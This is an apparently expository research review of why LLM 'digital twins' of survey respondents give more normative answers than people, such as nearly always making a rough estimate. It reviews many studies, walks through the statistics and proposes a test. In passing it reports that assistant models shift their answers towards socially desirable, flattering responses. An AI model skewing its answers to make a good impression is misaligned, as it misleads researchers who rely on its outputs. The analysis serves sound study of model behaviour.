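Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. For two options chosen by shares p and 1 − p, it is

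H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One study compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Where people nearly all agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that level, tuned models did worse than their base models.

With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Synthesis, at 71.5%, has an entropy of 0.86. Guesstimation has an entropy of 0.97, counting only whether people guesstimated. Both questions therefore fall in the range where tuning does harm. Entropy is a better guide than whether the task is a single question or a repeated game, and it fits the larger gap on guesstimation, the more divisive question.

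Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each stage of training penalises. A base model is penalised heavily during text prediction for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so it learns to cover all the possibilities. Training on rewards then penalises it for giving probability to anything except the best-scoring answer, so the tuned model learns to concentrate on that answer. In their statistical analysis, they attributed a loss of 1.74 points to this concentration, but a gain of 6.46 points to the other effects of tuning. The gain probably arises because tuned models follow instructions better.

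Tuned models scored higher overall. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 and GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, while the best base model scored 15.90. Claude's score fell to 39.46 when it reasoned first, and GPT-4.1's fell to 33.11 when the researchers asked it to think step by step. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation is a poor way to imitate people who answered by rule of thumb.

The comparison between base and tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the researchers questioned them differently. They read base models' probabilities for the options directly, but asked tuned models to write down a percentage for each option. They chose this method because tuned models' written percentages were consistently closer to the human results than the probabilities behind their own answers.

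That finding suggests that a tuned model can predict how people divide better than its choices show. In the twin study, GPT-4.1 had to choose an answer 1,323 times and never had to estimate what share of people would guesstimate. The template asked for the number of the chosen option before its text, so each choice depended largely on the probability of a single digit. A model can pick the same digit every time even if it correctly predicts that people will disagree.

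### Answers that make a good impression

Raters may reward an answer for making a good impression as well as for being correct. Psychologists call people's tendency to give answers that reflect well on them social desirability, and models show something similar. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine instruction-following models invented personas with set personality profiles. When the models rated themselves on ordinary scales, their answers shifted strongly towards the socially preferred ones. The shift was much smaller when they had to choose between two equally flattering statements, and their answers still largely matched the intended profiles.

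Hu and colleagues also found that even the best models often did worse than assuming an even split when predicting answers to a test of Machiavellianism (willingness to manipulate others) and to questions about conspiracy theories. An assistant whose training discourages such attitudes may estimate poorly how many people hold them.

Twins seem to have the same problem. Peng and colleagues labelled 55 of their 164 outcomes as having a socially desirable answer, such as being willing to donate organs. The correlation between twins and people was significantly lower on these outcomes than on the others, after allowing for differences in subject and format. Twins also appeared more likely to give the desirable answer, though the researchers call this evidence descriptive. For example, twins were more willing than people to pay higher taxes for better healthcare for everyone.

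A lower correlation is weak evidence on its own, because it only means that twins ranked people less well. That could happen because all the twins gave the admirable answer, or because they guessed badly in both directions. When organ donors had to sign up, twins were slightly less likely than people to do so, which we wouldn't expect if twins always chose the nobler option.

It is also unclear whether guesstimating makes a better impression than declining, since nobody needs to be ashamed of wanting more data. Peng and colleagues did not apply the label "social desirability" to most outcomes in the Quantitative Intuition study. Human participants' scores on a standard test of social desirability correlated only 0.097 with their ratings of their own quantitative mindset, so the people most concerned with making a good impression claimed to be barely more quantitative than the others.

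But training that favours helpful replies may make an assistant less likely to choose "I would need more information", even where a survey participant would see nothing wrong with it. Okada and colleagues' method could separate this effect from any tendency to treat guesstimating as correct. The option to decline could be reworded to say that the person would ask for the two missing figures and give a reliable number the next day, which sounds at least as competent as a rough guess.

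## Third explanation: the personal data barely move the model

Peng and colleagues argue that the profiles mostly can't override the model's rewarded habit of giving helpful answers. On their account, the model starts from a default, the answer it would give for nobody in particular, and the profile shifts that default too little towards the person. They describe this in Bayesian terms, with the default as the prior belief, the profile as new evidence, and the twin's answer as the posterior belief that combines the two.

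Suppose a survey asks how worried people are about online tracking, on a scale from 1 to 7. The model's default is 5. One person's profile suggests a 2 and another's suggests a 6. If w is the weight the model puts on the profile, then

twin's answer = w × (answer the profile suggests) + (1 − w) × default

With w = 0.25, the twins answer 4.25 and 5.25, so they are only one point apart, while the two people are four points apart. The average also rises from 4 to 4.75, because the default is higher than the two people's average.

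A small w is sometimes appropriate. If a profile contains little about online tracking, the model should stay near the default, provided the default is close to what people in general answer.

In the formula, multiplying every twin's distance from the default by the same w changes the level and spread of the twins' answers, but not their correlation with the people's answers. The more worried person still has the more worried twin. If twins rank people badly, the model must also have misinterpreted the profiles, or the profiles must contain little information that helps predict people's answers.

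### What five hundred answers add

Peng and colleagues measured the size of the shift by running the same model with full, demographics-only and empty personas. They also included a benchmark that picks answers at random. The table gives averages across the outcomes.

| | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
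| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The default accounts for 88% of the full persona's gain in accuracy over random answers. It improves accuracy by 0.105. The 14 demographic facts add 0.012, and the hundreds of other answers add 0.002, a gain that is not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

The personal data help more with the correlation. The empty persona's prompt contains nothing about the person, but its correlation is still 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the version affected both the person's answer and the twin's. Demographics raise the correlation by 0.065 and the rest of the profile by another 0.052.

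These are averages, and on some outcomes the profile matters a lot. When participants rated how little control they felt they had, the correlation between their ratings and their twins' was 0.105 with demographics only and 0.555 with the full persona. Accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. So the profile helped the model rank participants by how little control they felt, but it didn't bring the twins' ratings much closer to the participants' own.

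The profile's length does not seem to be the obstacle. Peng and colleagues also tried a summary about a tenth as long, which replaced batches of questions with scores such as "26th percentile" for extraversion, and it performed about as well as the full text.

They then compared the answers directly, putting every question on a scale from 0 to 1. Full-persona twins, whose prompts contained two and a half hours of a person's answers, were on average 0.132 away from demographics-only twins, 0.175 away from empty-persona twins and 0.252 away from the person they modeled. Their answers were closer on average to those of a twin given no personal data than to that person's own.

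That comparison sets a slightly unrealistic standard for the twins, because people are not consistent either. When the Twin-2K-500 panel answered the same questions twice, their two answers differed by 0.183 on average. Those were different questions, but if people are about as inconsistent on these, a person's two answers would be as far apart as those of a full-persona twin and an empty one. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), which used twins built on GPT-4.1 mini, found that twins tended to do worse on questions where people were less consistent (a correlation of 0.62 across questions). The realistic room for improvement is from 0.252 to something like 0.18.

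### Less spread than people, but more than the evidence supports

If the default pulls every twin towards it, the twins' answers should vary less than the people's. The twins' standard deviation was smaller on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and significantly smaller on 140 of those. Peng and colleagues conclude that the answers are "overly 'shrunk' towards a base model".

But good predictions bunch together too. A weather forecaster who knows only the month will predict the same temperature for every day in June, and is right to do so. More generally, if predictions have a correlation of r with the outcomes, the ones with the smallest squared errors have a standard deviation of only

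r × (standard deviation of the outcomes)

On the Quantitative Intuition questionnaire's measure of people's own quantitative mindset, the correlation between the twins' scores and the human scores was 0.513. The human scores had a standard deviation of 0.451, so the best predictions with that correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.231. The twins' scores had a standard deviation of 0.355, which is less than the human scores varied but more than the twins' limited accuracy about each person justified.

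Where two twins differed by one point, the people they modelled differed by only 0.65 on average. The equivalent figure is 0.50 for people's intuitive mindset, and 0.39 and 0.34 for the two ratings of their organisation. If the twins had differed in the right direction but by too little, all four figures would be above 1.

Unlike a forecast, a simulated panel should show the full spread of human answers, including the variation that nobody can predict, so the bunching is a defect. But it is only weak evidence that the model gives the profile too little weight.

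In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found more direct evidence against that reading. They built 14,000 simulated participants, each based on one respondent to the European Social Survey. The prompt gave 31 facts about the person: their country, nine details such as age and health, and their ratings of 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions about attitudes, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in the models' answers could be predicted from those 31 facts.

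| | Predictable variation, as a share of all human variation | Correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.279 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.259 |

The personal facts affected the models' answers two to three times as much as they affected people's. The models also relied on different facts. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the value someone placed on equal treatment accounted for 67.0% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers but only 14.1% in people's. Country predicted people's answers better. The models put most weight on whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question, which is a sensible but overconfident guess about what people care about.

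The exception was a question about interest in politics, where the 31 facts produced less variation in the models' answers than in the people's (0.100 for Gemini and 0.054 for GPT-5-mini, against 0.208). Among people, 33.2% chose "quite interested", compared with 79.7% of Gemini's simulated participants and 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's. A fifth of people, but almost none of the simulated participants, said they were not interested at all. So personal data can shift a model's answers too much on most questions and still barely move it from its default answer on another. Guesstimation looks like one of those questions with a fixed default.

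Suchecki and Florès also removed, for each question, the three facts that had influenced GPT-5-mini the most. On average, this made the simulated participants agree more, which wouldn't happen in a real panel just because the researcher knew less about its members. The share giving the most common answer rose from 45.1% to 55.0%, although on some questions the answers became more varied.

### Whether the profiles hold the answer

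Twins could rank people poorly because the model makes bad use of the profiles, or because the profiles don't contain the information it needs. To separate the two, Peng and colleagues gave the same profiles to XGBoost, a conventional prediction method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. XGBoost can't predict answers to a question it wasn't trained on, so for each outcome the researchers trained it on some participants' real answers and used it to predict the others'.

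For the 106 outcomes with more than 650 participants, the correlation between XGBoost's predictions and people's answers stayed below 0.29, even when the training group grew from 50 people to 650. The predictions therefore explained less than 9% of the variation between people.

The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, matched XGBoost trained on about 180 people. For this comparison the researchers ran the twins at a temperature of 0, which raised their average correlation over all outcomes to 0.232. A method trained on hundreds of real answers did only somewhat better than the twins, so the low correlation is mostly due to the data.

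XGBoost needed answers from only about 75 people to match the twins' accuracy. The full profile was again barely more useful to it than demographics, so its advantage can't come from better information about individuals. More likely, 75 real answers are enough to roughly estimate the human average, which an LLM misses when its default answer is wrong.

Personal data may predict people's answers better than XGBoost's results suggest. With only 650 examples and some 500 possible predictors, XGBoost may miss patterns that a larger sample would reveal, and a different kind of profile might contain more information. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 591 people each do several decision tasks, such as choosing between gambles, learning which option pays best and dividing money with others. They trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from that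 person's choices in another. The new model predicted better than Centaur, a model trained on human choices without links between tasks, even for people who were not in its training data and when the two tasks were of different kinds. The improvement depended on giving the model behaviour from the person it was predicting. People's choices in one task evidently do help predict their choices in another to some extent, but the model had to be trained on linked choices to use this.

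A Twin-2K-500 profile includes some choices too, but no record of the person facing an incomplete set of figures at work.

### When personal data help

There is also evidence that models ignore useful facts. Binz and colleagues took what they knew about each participant, wrote it as an interview, and added it to the transcripts in Psych-201. The interview gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education, and sometimes a diagnosis or questionnaire scores. Adding it barely changed how well the models predicted the person's responses, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 (slightly better). The effect was equally small for base models, so post-training can't be the reason models don't use such facts.

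The same was true of experiments on development, where age is known to affect how people respond, so the models failed to benefit from informative data. However, each transcript already contained the person's earlier responses in the same session. A model given fifty of someone's choices may have little left to learn from their age.

Zhang and Ma got a more encouraging result with personality tests. They asked four models to answer items about the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) on behalf of real people, and varied what the prompt contained. The complete set of personal data gave the highest accuracy and correlations. Correlations were lower when the prompt contained only demographics or only the task. But using only the data most relevant to the Big Five worked nearly as well as using the complete set, and occasionally better. The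 results were much the same for a second group of participants, from a study of the Covid pandemic.

A profile therefore helps when it contains something close to the question. Someone's answers to one personality test are a good guide to their answers on another. This is also why the twins ranked people more accurately on the self-ratings of Quantitative Intuition than on the ratings of their workplaces.

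Even when the prompt includes relevant answers, predictions for individuals may improve only modestly. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used newer models to predict how 500 members of a long-running Dutch panel would answer later surveys, based on their earlier answers. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The last column shows how much the spread of simulated answers to a question differed from the spread of human answers, where 0 means identical.

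| What the prompt contained | Answers matching the person's | Distance between the spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Personal data raised the share of matching answers by about five points and reduced the distance between the spread of the simulated answers and that of the panel's answers by more than 40%. Different profiles made the simulated participants answer differently from one another, so their answers as a group looked more like the panel's, even though the model usually couldn't predict which person would give which answer.

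That makes the guesstimation result more striking. Only one twin declined, although you might expect a fair number to do so just from the variety among the 1,323 profiles in the prompts.

### Who would guess, and how many

The profiles may contain little that helps predict who will guesstimate. Even people's scores on the Quantitative Intuition questionnaire didn't significantly predict this, so a general personality test probably won't either.

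This is not conclusive, because the profile also has tests of cognitive abilities, and Peng and colleagues do not report whether people who did badly on those were less willing to guess. Anyone could check by training XGBoost on the public data to predict guesstimation. A correlation near zero between predicted and actual responses would mean that the profiles contained no usable information about it, while a correlation of 0.3 would mean that they did and that GPT-4.1 failed to use it.

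Either way, a strong default would hide a moderate signal. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

new odds = default odds × (how common the profile is among people who guess / how common it is among people who decline)

Suppose someone's profile is three times as common among people who decline. If the model's default matches the panel, the profile lowers the odds of guesstimating from 1.46 to 1 to 0.49 to 1, a probability of 33%, so the twin would usually decline. Now suppose the default is 126 to 1, which is roughly what produces 99.9% at a temperature of 0.7. The same profile lowers the odds to 42 to 1, or 97.7%, and the temperature setting raises this to 99.5%. The twin would need five independent clues of that strength to become more likely to decline than to guesstimate. Most clues in a personality test are far weaker, and many overlap.

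Missing information and a biased default are different faults, although both make twins look alike. Missing information explains why the twins could not distinguish people who would guesstimate from those who wouldn't, but not why 99.9% of the twins guesstimated. A well-calibrated predictor with no information about individuals would give each person a 59.4% probability of guesstimating. Twins that drew their answers from that probability would guesstimate about 59% of the time. They would often be wrong about individuals, but the normative gap would be close to zero.

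They would, however, get a worse score for accuracy. If 59.4% of people and 59.4% of twins guesstimate, with no connection between the two, the share of matching pairs is

(0.594 × 0.594) + (0.406 × 0.406) = 0.518

If every twin guesstimates, 59.4% of them match the people they model. A developer who chose between the two sets of twins by individual-level accuracy would pick this second set, which misrepresents the panel. The developer couldn't catch the mistake from the correlation either, because it is zero for the first set and undefined for the second.

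The default is even further from the human rate on probability matching. A calibrated predictor without personal data would choose the maximising strategy about 30% of the time, but the twins of all six models that Zhang and Ma tested chose it.

Weak personal data therefore can't produce the normative gap alone. The model must already give the normative answer by default, whether because of its knowledge and freedom from human limits or because of its training as an assistant. The weak data then leave that default in place for nearly everyone.

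Running the guesstimation and synthesis questions with the empty persona would show whether GPT-4.1's default is the source. Peng and colleagues report the rates for these questions only for twins with full personas. If GPT-4.1 guesstimates 99.9% of the time with the empty persona, the profiles made no difference. If the rate is only 60%, the profiles must have pushed the twins towards guessing. This is plausible because every profile records someone who answered hundreds of questions in a row, including hard ones about numbers, and the prompt instructs the model to stay consistent with that person's past answers. A model could reasonably infer that such a person doesn't decline to answer.

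## Whether the gap can be closed

All three explanations fit a guesstimation rate of 99.9%, but they make different predictions about what would lower it.

Twins may give the normative answer more often than people because the model has too much knowledge and never gets tired or embarrassed. If so, using a base model should leave most of the gap in place, because it has much the same knowledge and doesn't get tired either. A more capable model should have a gap at least as large. Extra facts about the person shouldn't help much, because they don't remove any of the model's knowledge.

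If post-training causes the gap, a base model should decline about as often as people do. The assistant made from it might still give the right figure when asked what share of people would decline, because post-training rewards correct answers.

If twins give the normative answer too often because personal data have too little influence, better data, or a model that uses them better, should lead some twins to give a non-normative answer. Otherwise, changing the model would matter only by changing the default answer.

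Training on real human choices should narrow the gap in all three cases, because it penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a choice that 40% of people make. It is therefore a promising remedy, but its success would be weak evidence about the cause.

### Other models and other temperatures

Peng and colleagues also built twins with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained further on the panel's answers. None significantly outperformed the original GPT-4.1. Setting the original GPT-4.1's temperature to 0 gave the best results, raising the average correlation across people from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752.

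These comparisons are reported only as averages over outcomes, without guesstimation or synthesis rates for each model, so they don't show whether any of the models closed the gap. A model that closed it could even have lower average accuracy than one that didn't, because twins that declined to guesstimate at the human rate, but at random, would match fewer people than twins that all guesstimated.

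A temperature of 0 gives the best correlation but makes the twins' answers more uniform. Raising the temperature lowers the guesstimation rate, but far too slowly to close the gap. The table shows this, starting from odds of about 126 to 1 in the model's own probabilities.

| Temperature | Twins that would guesstimate |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.2% |
| 1.5 | 96.2% |
| 2 | 91.8% |
| 12.7 | 59.4% |

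OpenAI doesn't allow temperatures above 2, and at 12.7 the model would pick words almost at random, so it couldn't fill in the survey form. A high temperature wouldn't work for probability matching in any case, because only about 30% of people maximise, and raising the temperature moves a two-way choice towards 50% but never past it.

The choice of model matters on some tasks. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced far more of the human results than the other models did, but its twins still all maximised on the probability matching task.

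The evidence on written answers, like those to the synthesis question, comes from market research. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared people with twins built on Gemini and on GPT-5 mini. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (quick and intuitive) to 4 (slow and deliberate). On both tasks tested, the twins built on each model gave significantly more deliberate answers than the people they modelled. Switching developers therefore doesn't seem to remove the tendency. But both models are assistants, so the comparison can't show whether the tendency comes from post-training or from something else they have in common.

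There appears to be no published test of the guesstimation and synthesis questions on a model released in the second half of 2026. Newer models might do better, since GPT-6 Sol rarely revealed secrets in Zhang's role-playing scenes. However, a twin's profile doesn't state whether the person would rather not guess.

### Training on human choices

When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, each example had a blank questionnaire as the input and one person's completed questionnaire as the output. The model had to predict the first answers with no information about the person, and the later ones from the answers before them. In principle this is good training for imitating a panel, because the examples show how often people get the numeracy and bias questions wrong.

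However, each completed questionnaire repeats all the questions, so the model could copy most of the text it learned to produce. The answers that reveal human error were a very small part of that text. The training also made the model worse at following instructions, and the researchers had to change their prompts to get answers in a consistent format. The lack of improvement is therefore only weak evidence against training on human answers.

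Centaur, a model built to predict human behaviour, was trained on much more behavioural data. Its developers started with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it on 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data, it predicted people better, with an effect of d = 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48. By comparison, instruction tuning made predictions worse by an average of 0.11.

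Centaur's training is a form of post-training, so post-training doesn't have to make a model less like people. The effect seems to depend on whether the training rewards the correct answer or the answer a person gave.

Centaur did less well as a digital twin. In tests by Peng and colleagues, it was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B but less accurate than GPT-4.1. This is largely compatible with the findings of Binz and colleagues, who also found that Centaur improved on Llama but did not compare it with GPT-4.1.

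Peng and colleagues suggest three reasons why Centaur fell short. It had been trained to answer one question at a time, while the surveys present many at once. The surveys may also differ too much from the experiments it was trained on, and it had not been trained to use information about a person. The researchers gave it the short version of each profile because long prompts worsened its performance.

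The scoring may also matter. Binz and colleagues scored a model by the probability it assigned to each person's response. Peng and colleagues ran Centaur at a temperature of 0, so its twins would all have guesstimated even if it had learned the human rate perfectly. A fair test would use a temperature of 1 or record the probabilities.

Asano and colleagues trained the model Cross-Centaur on pairs of tasks done by the same person. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) when models predicted someone's choices in one type of task from their choices in a different type.

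| Type of task to predict | Qwen3-14B base | Qwen3-14B with reasoning | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 0.883 | 1.278 | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Weighing risk, reward and delay | 0.735 | 0.934 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Learning categories and estimating values | 0.819 | 1.226 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.181 | 1.530 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur did best on every type, but on three of the four it was barely ahead of a base model that had no special training on human choices. Centaur did worse than the base model on those three. The reasoning model was far behind all of them.

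In this comparison, avoiding the usual post-training mattered much more than adding human data, which supports the view that post-training causes much of the mismatch between models and people. But the loss heavily penalises overconfidence, so the reasoning model may have ranked many of the right answers first and scored poorly only because of its overconfidence.

### Describing the person and the situation

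If twins overlook what a profile reveals about someone's reasoning, stating it explicitly should help. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tried this for 100 members of the Twin-2K-500 panel. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each person's survey record in three parts, on their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. The part on decisions named the kinds of error the person had made on cognitive tests and predicted which biases they were likely to show, including probability matching. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, then answered as each person.

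The new profiles raised overall accuracy over the raw record by 1.27 percentage points with nano and 1.19 with mini. The gains on the bias experiments were only 0.84 points with nano and 0.53 with mini, and the gain with mini was not statistically significant. Most of the overall improvement came from the description of what people value, which helped the models predict what those people would buy. Adding the part on decisions to the background information improved accuracy on the bias experiments by 0.59 points with nano and not at all with mini.

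A written account of how someone reasons, mistakes included, barely improved the simulation of that person's judgement. The accounts may not have been very good. Ye and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini that most of these biases have no reliable link with cognitive ability, so the model may have had little information to work from. They also measured accuracy, not the normative gap, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

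The model may also misunderstand the situation. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests two kinds of help on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Context formation means telling the model exactly how the experiment works, and context navigation means guiding its reasoning once it understands the task accurately.

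When the task was to estimate how demand for a product changes with its price, explaining the experiment was enough. A model that is given only a high price may infer a more expensive shop with richer customers, but it has no reason to if it is told that the researchers varied only the price. In two more complicated games, about buying and crowdfunding, players had to draw conclusions from what others did, and the models needed both an explanation of the experiment and guidance on how to reason. Better reasoning models needed less of this guidance but still needed an accurate description of the task.

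Guesstimation is simple by this standard because nobody else's choice matters, and a better description of the respondent's situation might be enough to close the gap. The prompt could explain that the respondent is a paid panel member several minutes into a long survey, and that a good estimate earns no bonus. Without these details, GPT-4.1 may treat the question as a test of skill. The original prompt already told the model to account for human limitations and biases, so a general reminder is evidently too weak.

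Guiding the model's reasoning is riskier. If the prompt mentions that many people avoid guessing, and 40% of twins then decline to answer, the researchers have supplied the result. They would also need to know the human rate beforehand to decide how strongly to word the hint. In another study, GPT-4.1 overshot the human level of bias when it was explicitly told to simulate it.

### Asking how many people would guess

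All these remedies have the model answer as one person at a time. A researcher could instead ask the model what share of people would choose each answer. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call answering in role "emulation" and predicting the shares "estimation". They compared the two on 59 four-option questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey.

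They tested three base models and the assistants made from them. For emulation, a model gave free-form interview answers, and another model sorted these into the four options. For estimation, it wrote down a percentage for each option. The researchers did this for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. They measured the error by total variation distance,

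distance = ½ × Σ |simulated share − real share|

which is the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated results to match the real ones.

| | In role, base | In role, assistant | Estimating, base | Estimating, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

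On this measure, the twins' error on guesstimation is 0.405, which is typical of an assistant playing a role. Base models playing a role did better than the assistants in every comparison. The assistants ran at a temperature of 1.5 to make their answers more varied, but they still gave largely the same answers.

However, the base models did only about as well as dividing people evenly among the four options, which gives an error of 0.271. They did clearly beat an even split on a second measure, which penalizes near misses on the scale less than distant ones. They also got the differences between groups roughly right, but at about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them.

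The assistants were much better at estimating than at answering in role, and in two of the three pairs they estimated better than the base model. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, at 0.142. These results, like those of Hu and colleagues, suggest that an assistant can estimate fairly well how people's answers divide without using that information when it plays one of those people. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant playing a Republican is still an assistant imitating one, so all its imitations resemble one another. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes a model's output less varied.

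Researchers could ask GPT-4.1 for the probability that a given person would guesstimate, then have a program draw the twin's answer at random using that probability. If the model gave about 60% for everyone, the gap would almost disappear.

Separate random draws break the links between a person's answers. Someone who declines one estimate is probably more likely to decline the next, but two independent draws would not reflect this. The program could add each drawn answer to the profile before sending the next question, but this would require many more requests to the model.

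A more serious concern is that the estimates might be wrong. Newspapers often report opinion polls but rarely report how many people refuse to make a rough guess. When Li and colleagues asked models how hard students would find exam questions, the stronger models underestimated the difficulty. Even if the error were as low as Claude Opus 4.6's average, a 14-point gap would remain on guesstimation, about a third of the present gap.

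### Correcting the answers afterwards

Researchers who have some human answers to a question can use them to adjust the twins' answers. Zhang and Ma tried two ways of doing this on Big Five personality items.

The first was equipercentile equating, which changes the twins' answers so that their distribution matches the human one. For example, if 10% of people chose the lowest option on a scale, the lowest 10% of twins' answers become that option, with ties broken at random. This consistently worsened the correlation across people. On guesstimation, where all but one of the twins gave the same answer, equating would make about 40% of them, picked at random, decline.

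The second method used regression to learn a fixed correction for each item from a sample of human answers. It removed most of the difference between the average trait scores of people and twins but hardly changed how well the twins ranked people on an item. Adding the twin's original answer to the regression improved its predictions of each person's pattern of answers across items, so the twins' answers about personality still contained useful information.

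Their guesstimation answers contain almost none. Consider prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a smaller human sample. In its simplest form,

corrected share = (share among all twins) + (share among sampled people − share among their twins)

If 99.9% of all the twins guesstimate and 99.9% of the sampled people's twins do too, the two figures cancel, and the corrected estimate is the share of sampled people who guesstimate. The correction removes the bias, but the researchers could have got the same answer without the twins.

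*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) applies a refined version of this method to the Twin-2K-500 panel. It divides the human sample among the questions according to how hard the twins' errors are to correct on each. Using twins would not reduce the number of people needed for guesstimation.

Two randomly chosen people give a better estimate of the guesstimation rate, on average, than 1,323 twins. With n people, the expected squared error is 0.594 × 0.406 / n, or 0.241/n, which is 0.121 for two people. The twins' squared error is 0.405², or 0.164. Across all outcomes, Peng and colleagues calculated that the twins' estimate of an average was about as good as one from ten people.

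Researchers can correct the gap only on questions they have already asked people, because a correction learned on one question can't safely be applied to another. The size of the gap varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks the twins show a bias that the people don't.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful next step would be to give the original guesstimation and synthesis questions to a base model and the assistant made from it. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes both versions. With the full persona and again with the empty one, each model would answer once in role and once by estimating the share of people who would give a certain answer, or the chance that this particular person would. This makes eight conditions for each question.

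If the assistant doesn't give the normative answer far more often than people do, there is no gap to explain in that model family. Researchers should leave out the 54 questionnaire ratings, which may hint at the recommended answer. On the closed question, they should record the probability of each option instead of sampling one answer, and repeat the test with the options in the opposite order. The probabilities would show whether post-training changed which answer the model is most likely to give or only made the same answer more likely. On the open question, human coders should judge the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.

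The table shows how to interpret the main possible results for guesstimation.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Empty persona, in role: base model near 59%, assistant near 100% | Post-training creates the gap |
| Empty persona, in role: both near 100% | The gap comes from knowledge and the lack of human limits, and exists before post-training |
| Assistant near 100% in role, but estimates that about 60% of people would guess | The model has the right picture of people and doesn't use it in role |
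| Both models estimate that nearly everyone would guess | The model learned an over-rational picture of people from text |
| Full persona: only the base model gives lower probabilities to people who really declined | The profiles contain useful information, and the assistant's strong default hides it |
| Full persona: neither model separates people who guessed from people who declined | The profiles probably lack the information |
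| Assistant near 59% with the empty persona, near 100% with the full one | The profiles themselves push twins towards guessing |

Several of these explanations could be true together. For instance, post-training could make the normative answer the default, and the profiles could contain too little information to override it.

A rate near 59% from the base model would be ambiguous on its own, because a model that couldn't interpret the question might split its probability evenly and land close to the human figure by chance. The experiment therefore also needs questions with very different human rates, such as probability matching, where few people maximise, and an easy question that nearly everyone gets right. If the base model came close to the human rate on all of them, a failure to interpret the questions would be an unlikely explanation.

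The evidence doesn't show which result to expect. Base models did better when answering in role on the Pew questions, but tuned models usually did better on the one-shot decisions that Shapira and colleagues studied.

If post-training is responsible, Olmo 3 could be used for a further test, because its developer also releases versions from between post-training stages. A jump in guesstimation after training on example conversations would suggest that the model had copied a habit of always giving an answer. If the jump came after training on preferences between replies, a preference for forthcoming answers would be the more likely cause. A jump only after training on mathematics and programming would point to rewards for being correct.

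## What the gap does to an experiment's results

A researcher who asks these twins the guesstimation question will get 99.9%, whatever the cause of the gap. How much harm this does depends on what the researcher wants to know. Peng and colleagues published the percentages for guesstimation and synthesis but did not calculate how such gaps would affect a study. The calculations below start from those percentages.

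### Estimating an average

The twins overstate the human guesstimation rate by 40.5 points. Dividing this error by the standard deviation of people's answers makes it comparable with errors on other scales. When a share p of people say yes, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which here is √(0.594 × 0.406) = 0.491. The error is 0.405 / 0.491 = 0.82 standard deviations, more than twice the study's average of 0.352. The error for synthesis is 0.63 standard deviations.

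It may be easier to think of the error in terms of people. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, count a simulator as worth r people if its squared error equals the expected squared error of asking r people at random. For a yes-or-no question,

r = p(1 − p) / error²

| | People | Twins | Squared error | Worth in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesstimation | 59.4% | 99.9% | 0.164 | 1.5 |
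| Synthesis | 71.5% | 99.8% | 0.080 | 2.5 |
| Probability matching | About 30% | 100% | 0.490 | 0.4 |

On probability matching, one person picked at random is a better guide to the panel, on average, than all the twins together.

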